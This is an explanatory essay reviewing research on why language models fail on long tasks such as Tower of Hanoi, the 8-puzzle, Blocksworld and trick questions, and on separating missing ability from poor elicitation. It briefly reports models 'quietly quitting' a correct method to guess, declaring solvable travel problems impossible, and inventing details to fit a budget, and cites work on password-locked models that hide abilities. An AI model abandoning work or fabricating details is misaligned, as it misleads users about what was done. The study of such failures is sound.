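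Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake in a task, and in Tower of Hanoi the first illegal move already makes the answer wrong. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model can still correct itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that AI agents in 2,518 runs rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. The paper argues that if recovery is possible, success on a long task depends mainly on how often the agent notices that something has gone wrong.

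When the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested used reasoning, earlier mistakes did not harm their later answers, even if every earlier reply was wrong. The models' reasoning text did not refer back to those replies, which may explain why. Deleting older turns from the conversation helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

In a further test, the researchers gave each model many words in one turn and measured how many it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. No model managed more than six when answering directly. The next table gives the results for four reasoning models from 2025 and the step error rate each result would imply if errors were independent.

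| Model | Steps in one turn at 80 percent accuracy | Implied step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,800 |

Written steps therefore raised the limit from a handful of additions to hundreds or thousands, and the remaining errors are consistent with a very low error rate per step. A model can add numbers in any order and combine partial sums, so the task does not strictly require a long chain of dependent steps. The limit may be lower on tasks where each step needs the exact result of the one before.

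### Steps that the model leaves out

Both error formulas assume that the model attempts every step. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, found that this assumption holds less often as procedures get longer. They gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 calculations, such as "S₃ = S₁ + S₂" and then "S₄ = S₃ − S₂". The models had to follow the list exactly and return the final number. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent with 5 steps to 20 percent with 95.

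Accuracy would have fallen far more steeply if the errors had been independent. An accuracy of 63 percent over 5 steps implies an error rate of about 9 percent per step, which would leave almost no correct answers after 95 steps. However, these figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely by model and operation. Some models could hardly do the task at any length, and the models were about 35 percentage points more accurate on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced numbers with up to 190 digits, so some of the failures reflect the difficulty of calculating with very large numbers rather than the length of the procedure.

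Many replies to the longer procedures contained no answer. The share with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. The models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. The share of replies with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 54 points for a small Qwen3 model. Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching the text for labels such as "Step 12", so they may have missed steps that the models worked through without such labels.

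Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when calculations could draw on any of the previous seven results instead of only the most recent ones. The number of steps stayed the same, so length alone does not determine how likely a model is to make a mistake.

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, observed models abandoning a correct method and guessing instead. Their task uses a grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols. For example, one rule might define S as A followed by B, while other rules define what A and B can consist of. The model receives a grammar with up to 500 rules and a string of up to 50 symbols, and must decide whether the rules can produce the string. Standard methods need about eight times as much work when the string doubles in length.

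On small grammars and short strings, the better models often worked through the rules correctly. On the largest grammars, all eight models fell to about 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall, at 70.4 percent.

GPT-5 sorted the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the rules and arguments about whether the string seemed likely. Attempts to apply the rules were most common on short strings and quickly became rarer as the strings got longer. One reply rejected a string for lacking a symbol that did not occur in the grammar. The answer happened to be right, so its score alone would have suggested that the model had followed the rules.

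As in the Apple study, the number of tokens rose at first, peaked at about a tenth of the limit and then fell, although the work required kept growing. o3 and o4-mini showed this pattern too. OpenAI hides their reasoning, so Petty and colleagues infer from the token counts that these models also switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The inference is plausible because accuracy also fell, which a legitimate shortcut would not explain.

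Accuracy can therefore fall on longer problems because the model makes mistakes in the steps or because it skips steps. In the second case, the step error rate on short problems is a poor guide to performance on long ones, because the model is no longer using the same method.

The RELIC prompt allowed any strategy, so a prompt that required a full derivation might have kept the models following the rules for longer. An instruction alone may not be enough, since the models that Panda and colleagues tested were told to follow the procedure exactly and still left steps out. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem by using software to request each move separately, so the model had no chance to skip one.

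## Choosing the next move

Requesting moves one at a time worked for Tower of Hanoi partly because the prompt contained a rule for finding the next move. Most planning problems come without such a rule, so the model has to choose a move (move selection) as well as carry it out and work out the resulting position (execution). A model that never makes an illegal move can still fail by choosing legal moves that don't lead to a solution.

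### A position with four legal moves

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3-by-3 frame. Each move slides an adjacent tile into the gap. The player has to get from a mixed-up position, such as the one on the left, to the ordered one on the right.

```
1 3 6        1 2 3
4 _ 2        4 5 6
7 5 8        7 8 _
```

Four moves are legal here, and the shortest solution takes six. One way to compare the four moves is to add up each tile's distance from its final place, counted in squares along rows and columns. This total is 6 before the move.

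| Tile moved | Total distance afterwards | Fewest moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |

Moving the 5 is a mistake, even though it puts the 5 in its final place and looks as good as moving the 2 by total distance. The shortest solution from there begins by moving the 5 back out. A list of legal moves doesn't show this, so the player has to look several moves ahead or know a method that makes looking ahead unnecessary.

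### Solving the 8-puzzle without tools

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 random 8-puzzles of varying difficulty. The models could not run code and had up to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes per reply.

The researchers compared three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second added three worked examples, including the position above, that showed the board after every move. The third used the same examples but listed the total distance for each legal move before giving the chosen one.

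GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8 percent of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22 percent with the worked examples and 30 percent with the scored moves. GPT-5-mini also solved 8 percent with the rules alone, but the examples lowered its score, and it often gave up or asked for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in the whole first round, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. These two mostly failed in execution, by making illegal moves.

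When a model failed, it got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position it had reached. Some retries came with no feedback, some with a description of the error, and some with both the description and the length of the shortest solution. With the fullest feedback and the scored examples, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30 to 68 percent. Its successful runs averaged 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, though 21 moves would have been enough.

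Gemini and GPT-5-mini had success rates of at most 18 percent, and both reached their highest rate without any feedback. Their gains seem to have come from the extra attempts and the saved progress. When the prompt contained the ordinary worked examples, more detailed feedback lowered the success rate of both GPT-5 models.

Schepanowski and Ling then had a program handle part of the execution. It gave the model the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and the model replied with the number of the tile to move. The program made the move and prompted the model again, up to a limit of 50 moves. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini did so in 92 percent of runs and Llama in 86 percent. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided loops but reached the move limit in 68 percent of runs. It made about 47 legal moves per puzzle and reduced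 the total distance by only about six.

The researchers conclude that the models are poor at planning even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. But when GPT-5-Thinking wrote out a whole solution, it could follow one plan from start to finish. With the program, it had to start planning again at every move, with no record of the positions it had already visited. The prompt also told it not to undo its last move, so a model that moved the 5 in the position above could not move it back, which was the best way out.

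The new prompt had no worked solutions, so it is fairest to compare it with the prompt that gave only the rules. On that comparison, GPT-5-Thinking's score fell from about four puzzles to none, a small difference. The result shows that a list of legal moves does not help enough, but it is weaker evidence about how well the model can plan when it keeps its plan in view.

### The move limit and the ban on code

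The 50-move limit cannot explain the loops, which ended most runs before the models reached it. It may have kept GPT-5-mini from solving some puzzles. No 8-puzzle needs more than 31 moves, but a player who takes detours can easily need more than 50, as some of GPT-5-Thinking's successful runs probably did. But the researchers estimate that, at GPT-5-mini's rate of progress, a typical puzzle could have taken it well over 100 moves.

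The ban on code mattered more. Schepanowski and Ling defend it by arguing that a search program would solve the puzzle without the model having to plan, so the test would measure programming. The ban is reasonable for their question, but it means the scores do not show what the models could achieve with ordinary tools.

A 2025 forum post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, describes what can happen without the ban. The user gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three gaps. After repeatedly "double-checking" its solution, Claude gave one in which pieces vanished and reappeared. In another conversation, the user first asked how to find the shortest solution to this kind of puzzle, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When the user then gave it the same puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the correct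 15-move solution.

The elicitation thesis fits this case well, since Claude knew the method but used it only after the user asked about methods. However, this is one user's experience, and the computer carried out the method, as with the Hanoi programs.

### Worked examples for stacking blocks

Before reasoning models existed, researchers hoped to teach a model a planning method by showing it worked examples. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that the Apple study later used. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack in a given order. The player only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn.

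The table gives the percentage of 261 such problems that each model solved. The prompts run from the most general to the most specific.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples explaining why each action is legal | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples of a method for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
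| Examples of building one stack from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Examples close to the task helped a lot, while examples of a format that works for any planning problem helped little or not at all. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns instead of learning a procedure. The table supports a weaker claim, because examples of the method for all Blocksworld problems brought most of the gain, and Claude did better with them than with the examples closest to the task. The better evidence for their conclusion is that accuracy fell quickly once the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the same procedure works for a stack of any height.

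They also use arithmetic expressions with many nested brackets to argue that accumulated errors were not the cause. Every intermediate result was a single digit, so only 118 different calculations could occur. GPT-4 Turbo got all 118 right when asked one at a time, but with worked examples it solved only about half of the full expressions. This does not rule out accumulated errors, because a model may make more mistakes on a calculation inside a long text than on the same calculation alone, as the noise account of errors predicts.

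### Reasoning models against planning programs

These results are out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 newly generated tasks of eight kinds, based on an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers compared the models with conventional planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task.

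In a second version of each task, random strings replaced all the names, so a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block is. The renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
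| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner, and its performance dropped only slightly when the names were removed. Several of the models' correct plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. The planners still need far less computation, usually only seconds on one processor core.

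The scores for each kind of task suggest that choosing moves is still hard when the player has to look ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats, and it solved all 45 tasks of one such kind. It solved 15 of 45 tasks in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, where a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. The best planner solved 22.

On Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach the same general method with examples. The method makes the plan longer than necessary but the moves much easier to choose.

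Smaller models may lack this ability to look ahead even when they write out steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. They then used a statistical method from educational testing to infer how many separate abilities lay behind the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained the results best, combined as

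chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each ability the question requires, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

The first ability is reasoning about single actions, such as whether an action is legal and what position it leads to. The second is reasoning about the whole problem, such as whether a situation can ever arise or what must happen at some point in every successful plan. Using larger models and having them write out their steps improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. Choosing the next action seemed to involve both.

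Huang and colleagues also tried to elicit the second ability by prompting for it. The prompts helped most of the Qwen models but lowered the scores of all three Gemma models. Models seldom did better when they could keep files of visited positions and dead ends than when they wrote out their steps as usual. The study did not test models as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the weakness may shrink with further scale or training.

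### Wrong moves and wrong positions

Researchers can find out which part of a step fails by asking the model for both the move and the resulting position. Pushkin and Abbé did this with Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. o4-mini's errors on Checker Jumping were mostly in execution, as described earlier, but on Tower of Hanoi they came mainly from choosing the wrong move.

They checked the second finding by having o4-mini do only half of each Checker Jumping step, either finding the move or carrying out a given one, with 32 votes each time. Its accuracy on complete steps was close to its accuracy at carrying out a given move, so execution was the limiting factor.

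The Hanoi prompt included a rule for finding each move, so a wrong choice means that the model misapplied that rule. This failure differs from the one in the 8-puzzle, where the model had no good way to choose.

To handle the hard positions in Checker Jumping, the researchers used the eight-move answers described earlier, a method they call LEAD. It discards any answer that contradicts a move already made. Starting some of these answers one move earlier helps. On a board with 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50 percent of the time when it started at that step, 74 percent when it started one move earlier and 100 percent when it started two moves earlier.

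The earlier starts were essential. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76 percent to zero when every answer started from the current position, and to 28 percent when the answers stopped at the disputed move. The method uses about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. It also relies on the supplied strategy, so it makes execution more reliable but doesn't show that a model could find the strategy itself.

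### Losing at tic-tac-toe

Moves in tic-tac-toe are easy to execute, since each one only marks an empty square. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* quotes a player who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 in one conversation with the same strategy. The strategy was to make a fork, a move that creates two threats at once so the opponent can block only one. When encouraged to try something new, o1 seemed to change its moves at random or played mirror images of moves that had already lost.

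In the last game, o1 played well and came within one move of completing a column. The player set up another fork instead of blocking the column, to see what would happen. o1 conceded, although it could have won on its next move. It may have recognised the pattern from its earlier losses without checking whether it could win. Having those losses in the same conversation may also have contributed. The post does not report a game in a new conversation, which would have tested this.

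The post cites such failures as evidence that language models do not generalise well to new problems. It predicts that training could easily remove each failure, but argues that this would not show whether models generalise any better. A fair test would therefore need games that the model was not trained on.

### Walk or drive?

Some everyday questions also require choosing an action that serves the goal. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

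Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which additions to the prompt correct this mistake. The question gave the distance as 100 metres, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered it 20 times in each of six conditions. One addition, STAR, told the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| Added to the question | First answer was "drive" (%) |
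|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 30 |
| Role and STAR | 85 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95 |
| All of these and further background | 100 |

Telling the model where the car was helped much less than making it state the task before choosing. With the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The last three scores in the table are too close to rank with 20 attempts each, and the experiment covers only one question and one model.

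The order of the steps may matter as much as their content. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo put STAR inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which had more than 60 lines of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts with the short prompt, but with the long prompt it scored 0 percent for one user profile and 30 percent for another.

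The long prompt told the model to "lead with specifics". In a separate trial of the product, the reply began "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The reasoning steps came too late to influence the first answer, as in the 2022 control that placed them after the answer. Jo did not test the long prompt with only the "lead with specifics" instruction removed, so the prompt's length or the interview role may also have contributed.

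### Checking whether the model considered the car

A model that answers "drive" to the car wash question may just favour driving in general. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested this in *The Model Says Walk* with seven open models that had to answer directly. Six of them preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

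They then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ in one fact. In one pair, the item is first a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and then a lamp. A model that takes the hidden requirement into account should change its answer. The table shows how often models chose the action that meets the requirement.

| | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement removed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
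| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

Most models got nearly all the questions right when the requirement applied, but they also tended to answer as if it applied when it did not. Questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. On average, the models answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

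Li and colleagues also tested three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, and break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction made a model clearly better at telling the two versions apart, and the gain was four points. Jo did not ask a version of the car-wash question in which walking is right, so part of the effect of STAR could be a general push towards driving. But Li and colleagues did not test STAR, and three of their four models had little room to improve on the questions where the requirement applied.

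In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly that such mistakes are failures of elicitation. They wrote 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake 54.8 percent of the time. The researchers had selected requests that a strong model failed on, so this figure does not estimate how often models make the mistake in ordinary use.

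A follow-up test used cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. This shows that a model can state a fact correctly and still fail to act on it. But the test included only replies that mentioned the problem, so it provides little evidence about the many that never did.

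Telling the two tested models to check first whether the task was feasible also raised their scores. Wu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models have the knowledge and need help using it. But every request in their benchmark was impossible, so an instruction that made a model reject more requests, feasible or not, would also have raised its score.

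## How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment must vary both task size and elicitation to separate the two explanations. The experimenter gives one model short and long versions of a task, has it answer each version both directly and with written steps, and compares how steeply accuracy falls with task length under each way of answering.

### Two lengths and two ways of answering

The scores in this example are invented. The two cases differ only in how well the model does on long items when it writes out its steps.

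| | Short items (%) | Long items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, both cases | 80 | 40 |
| Written steps, case A | 99 | 97 |
| Written steps, case B | 99 | 60 |

In case A, accuracy falls by 40 points from short to long items with direct answers, but by only 2 with written steps. The model could do the long items and mostly needed to write out its steps, which points to elicitation. In case B, written steps help at both lengths, but accuracy still falls by 39 points, so elicitation explains some of the failures and the complexity of the longer task explains others.

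Testing only short items would show a rise from 80 to 99 percent in both cases. Testing only direct answers, as Fu and colleagues did with letter counting, would show a fall from 80 to 40 percent in both cases.

Differences in percentage points can mislead when scores are close to 100, so it helps to count errors as well. In case A, written steps remove 95 percent of the errors at both lengths. In case B, they remove 95 percent of the errors on short items but only a third on long ones.

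The formula for independent errors provides another check. If the long items take three times as many steps as the short ones, a constant error rate per step would lower accuracy from 99 to 97 percent, as in case A. A fall to 60 percent would require about fifty times as many steps. If the long items in case B have fewer steps than that, the model is probably making more errors per step or leaving steps out.

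Larni and colleagues' character-counting test came close to this design. Its results look more like case B, because accuracy fell on longer words even with reasoning turned on. The decline may look larger than it really was, though, because one of the models probably never reasoned.

The test needs items of at least two lengths, because accuracy can stay level over a wide range of lengths and then collapse. A model that looks like case A might look like case B on items twice as long.

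An experimenter can also change the earlier results that a step depends on. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, compares a model's scores on a step when the model gets no help, correct results for the earlier steps, or false ones. If correct results raise the score, at least some of the errors came from the earlier steps. If they don't, the step itself is probably the problem.

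### What can distort the comparison

Six problems can make one cause look like the other, and most of them have affected experiments on counting or planning.

| Problem | How it misleads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt supplies the algorithm | The gain may come from the method, not from writing out steps | Supply the method in the direct condition too |
| A tool does the work | A correct answer may show only that the model can write a program | Report scores with and without tools |
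| Extra tokens have no useful content | They may help by allowing more parallel computation | Compare written steps with filler text of the same length |
| The answer exceeds the output limit | Long items fail even if the model knows every step | Calculate the length of a correct answer in advance |
| Some items have no solution | The model scores zero whatever it answers | Check every item with a solver |
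| The experimenter reports the best of many prompts | The winning prompt may owe its score to luck | Choose the prompt on one set of items and test it on another |

Luck can produce a sizeable gain in measured accuracy. If an experimenter tries 20 prompts on 100 new items each, and the model's true accuracy is 50 percent with all of them, the best prompt will typically score about 59 percent. An experimenter creates a similar bias by searching hard for a good prompt in one condition and using the first that comes to mind in the other, so the search needs the same effort in both conditions.

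### Simple tasks made longer

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary and reasoning models on tasks that a program could make longer without changing the kind of reasoning they required. In one task, the model had to count how often each word on a list occurred in a paragraph. In another, it had to pick which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. In a third, it had to plan a travel route that visited enough cities within a budget. The researchers also used word problems with long chains of deductions.

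The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Claude ran without its thinking mode.

| Task | Size | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words | 1 word, short paragraph | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Counting words | 6 words, longer paragraph | 95 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| Logical formulas | 4 levels deep | 100 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| Logical formulas | 12 levels deep | 35 | 35 | 17 | 35 |
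| Travel planning | 10 cities, visit 5 | 100 | 90 | 34 | 70 |
| Travel planning | 20 cities, visit 8 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The results for the reasoning model o1 resemble case B. It handled longer tasks than the ordinary models did, but its accuracy eventually fell too. It scored 35 percent on the deepest formulas, where guessing would give 25 percent, and it fell below 40 percent at word counting once the paragraphs were more than ten times as long as those in the table.

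The evidence is weaker than a crossed experiment would provide, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they write out steps. The closest match was between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version, and which of them did better depended on the task. With three words to count in the longer paragraphs, the ordinary version solved 65 percent of the problems and the reasoning version solved 5 percent. On formulas eight levels deep, the ordinary version solved 27 percent and the reasoning version solved 45 percent.

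Most settings had only 20 problems, so a score in the middle of the range can easily be off by 20 points. For word counting and travel planning, the researchers gave each model five attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model that is right on 20 percent of attempts would pass 67 percent of problems, so these scores are unsuitable for estimating the error rate per step.

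Malek and colleagues argue that their tasks become more tedious with size, not more difficult, and that models fail because small errors build up. But for a language model, having more steps and more information to track makes a task more complex. The models also failed in other ways. In travel planning, they often tried a few routes and declared the problem impossible, or invented details that made a route fit the budget.

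### The pull of a familiar answer

Models can also fail by giving a well-known answer instead of the right one, an error that neither task complexity nor missing steps explains. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such errors from the way language models learn. A system that has learned to continue text in likely ways should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

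In tests on tasks with only one correct answer, GPT-4 was more accurate when that answer was a likely sequence of words. When it decoded a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, it was right 51 percent of the time if the hidden message was likely and 13 percent if it was unlikely. When it reversed a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 percent. In one counting example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that is much less common in text.

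The likely and unlikely messages require the same operations, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference in accuracy. Writing out the steps does not entirely remove the difference either. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 did better than earlier models on many of the same tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely ones.

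The follow-up also shows that two tasks can differ in difficulty even when a model scores high on both. o1 was almost perfect at making acronyms from the first letters of words, which is common, and from the second letters, which is rare, but it used far more tokens for the rare version. Sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order also seemed equally easy, but when every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order, the more common task. An experiment on task size therefore needs items hard enough to produce errors, and it should record token use as well as accuracy.

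### Famous puzzles made trivial

If a familiar answer can mislead a model, making a famous puzzle easier might lower the model's score. Malek and colleagues tested this with 97 well-known puzzles in the second half of their study. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. The researchers then changed the number of purple chameleons to 15, which makes it possible for each purple chameleon to meet a yellow one, so that all of them end up maroon.

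Every model did worse on the trivial versions. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for o3 (87.6 against 74.2 percent) to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.4 against 17.5 percent).

To test whether the familiar wording was responsible, the researchers rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a new setting and the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these 64 puzzles.

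| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All the models improved when the setting changed, so they could solve some of the trivial puzzles they had got wrong. But the effect is exaggerated because the puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still got the trivial version wrong, and to try another change if the models got it right. The gaps therefore do not show how often models fail on simplified puzzles in general. Some of the improvement in the new setting may also come from replacing questions chosen because models failed on them.

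The content of the answers is better evidence. In 38 of o1's 97 answers to the trivial puzzles, the researchers found material from the original puzzle. Of these 38 answers, 22 were wrong and included nearly the whole original solution. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 reached the right answer by working through the argument for the hard version and never mentioned the simple pairing.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick to spot. The models averaged 84.9 percent on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered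 ones. People did better on the altered ones, scoring 80.5 percent compared with 50.5 percent on the real riddles.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Remembering the riddle seems to have caused both effects. However, the study does not show whether writing out steps would have helped, because the prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, and no model used extended reasoning.

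In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) had models write out their reasoning on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. More structured prompts improved the answers to the altered puzzles, but those answers were still worse than the answers to the originals. Similarly, *MatheMagic* (2025) found that models told to calculate with changed rules of arithmetic fell back on ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain.

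These could be called failures of elicitation, since a different wording brings out the ability. But asking the model to write out its steps is an unreliable remedy here, because it can write out every step of a solution to the wrong puzzle. A crossed experiment should therefore also compare familiar and unfamiliar wordings, and ensure that the answers to long items are no less likely than the answers to short ones.

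### What "can" means

We have to distinguish a model's ability from its behaviour to say that it "can" solve a puzzle it has just got wrong. Cognitive scientists call these competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when someone prompts it to use that knowledge.

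Babies, for instance, drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently do expect objects to fall, and may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who used American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees are limited by their capacity for language. Letting a language model write out its steps is a similar test. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of inability than its original failure.

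*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Here, trying means that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, which does not require the model to have intentions. One way to test this is to change the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when the 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

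This rules out successes with other causes, such as a memorised answer of "three" to the question about "strawberry". It also affects how to count failures. A model that gives the original solution after the number of chameleons has changed is not responding to the relevant detail. On this account, its answer was not an attempt at the new puzzle, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could solve it.

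### A limit on help

One objection to the elicitation thesis is that it can excuse any failure. If a model gets a question wrong, a supporter can always say that the model was not really attempting the task, or that nobody has found the right prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists both parts of this problem as open questions: how to tell a missing ability from one that the prompt did not bring out, and how to prove that an ability is missing without testing every possible input.

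The reply is to decide in advance how much help the model may have. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt that tests whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary.

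By this standard, it is fair to tell the model to spell the word first in a letter-counting test, because the model still has to supply the letters. Using software to split a Hanoi puzzle into single moves is fair when testing whether the model can carry out moves, but not when testing whether it can organise the solution.

The limit should cover computation as well as information. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as what a system can achieve within fixed limits on work and input size. It separates what the system has stored from help it receives with the task.

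A testable claim might be that a certain model counts letters in English words of up to 20 letters with at least 95 percent accuracy. The model would use no tools and at most 500 tokens, and its prompt would be chosen using words that are not in the test. If the model scores 70 percent on a large sample, the claim is false. The model might still reach 95 percent with 5,000 tokens, but that claim needs its own test.

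"Cannot" needs a numerical limit too, because a model that picks its tokens at random will occasionally get the right answer by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates problems on which a model's chance of success is practically zero from those it solves reliably, with uncertain cases in between. If a model fails all of 128 independent attempts at a problem, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance of success is below about 2.3 percent. This bound applies only to the prompt and settings used in those attempts.

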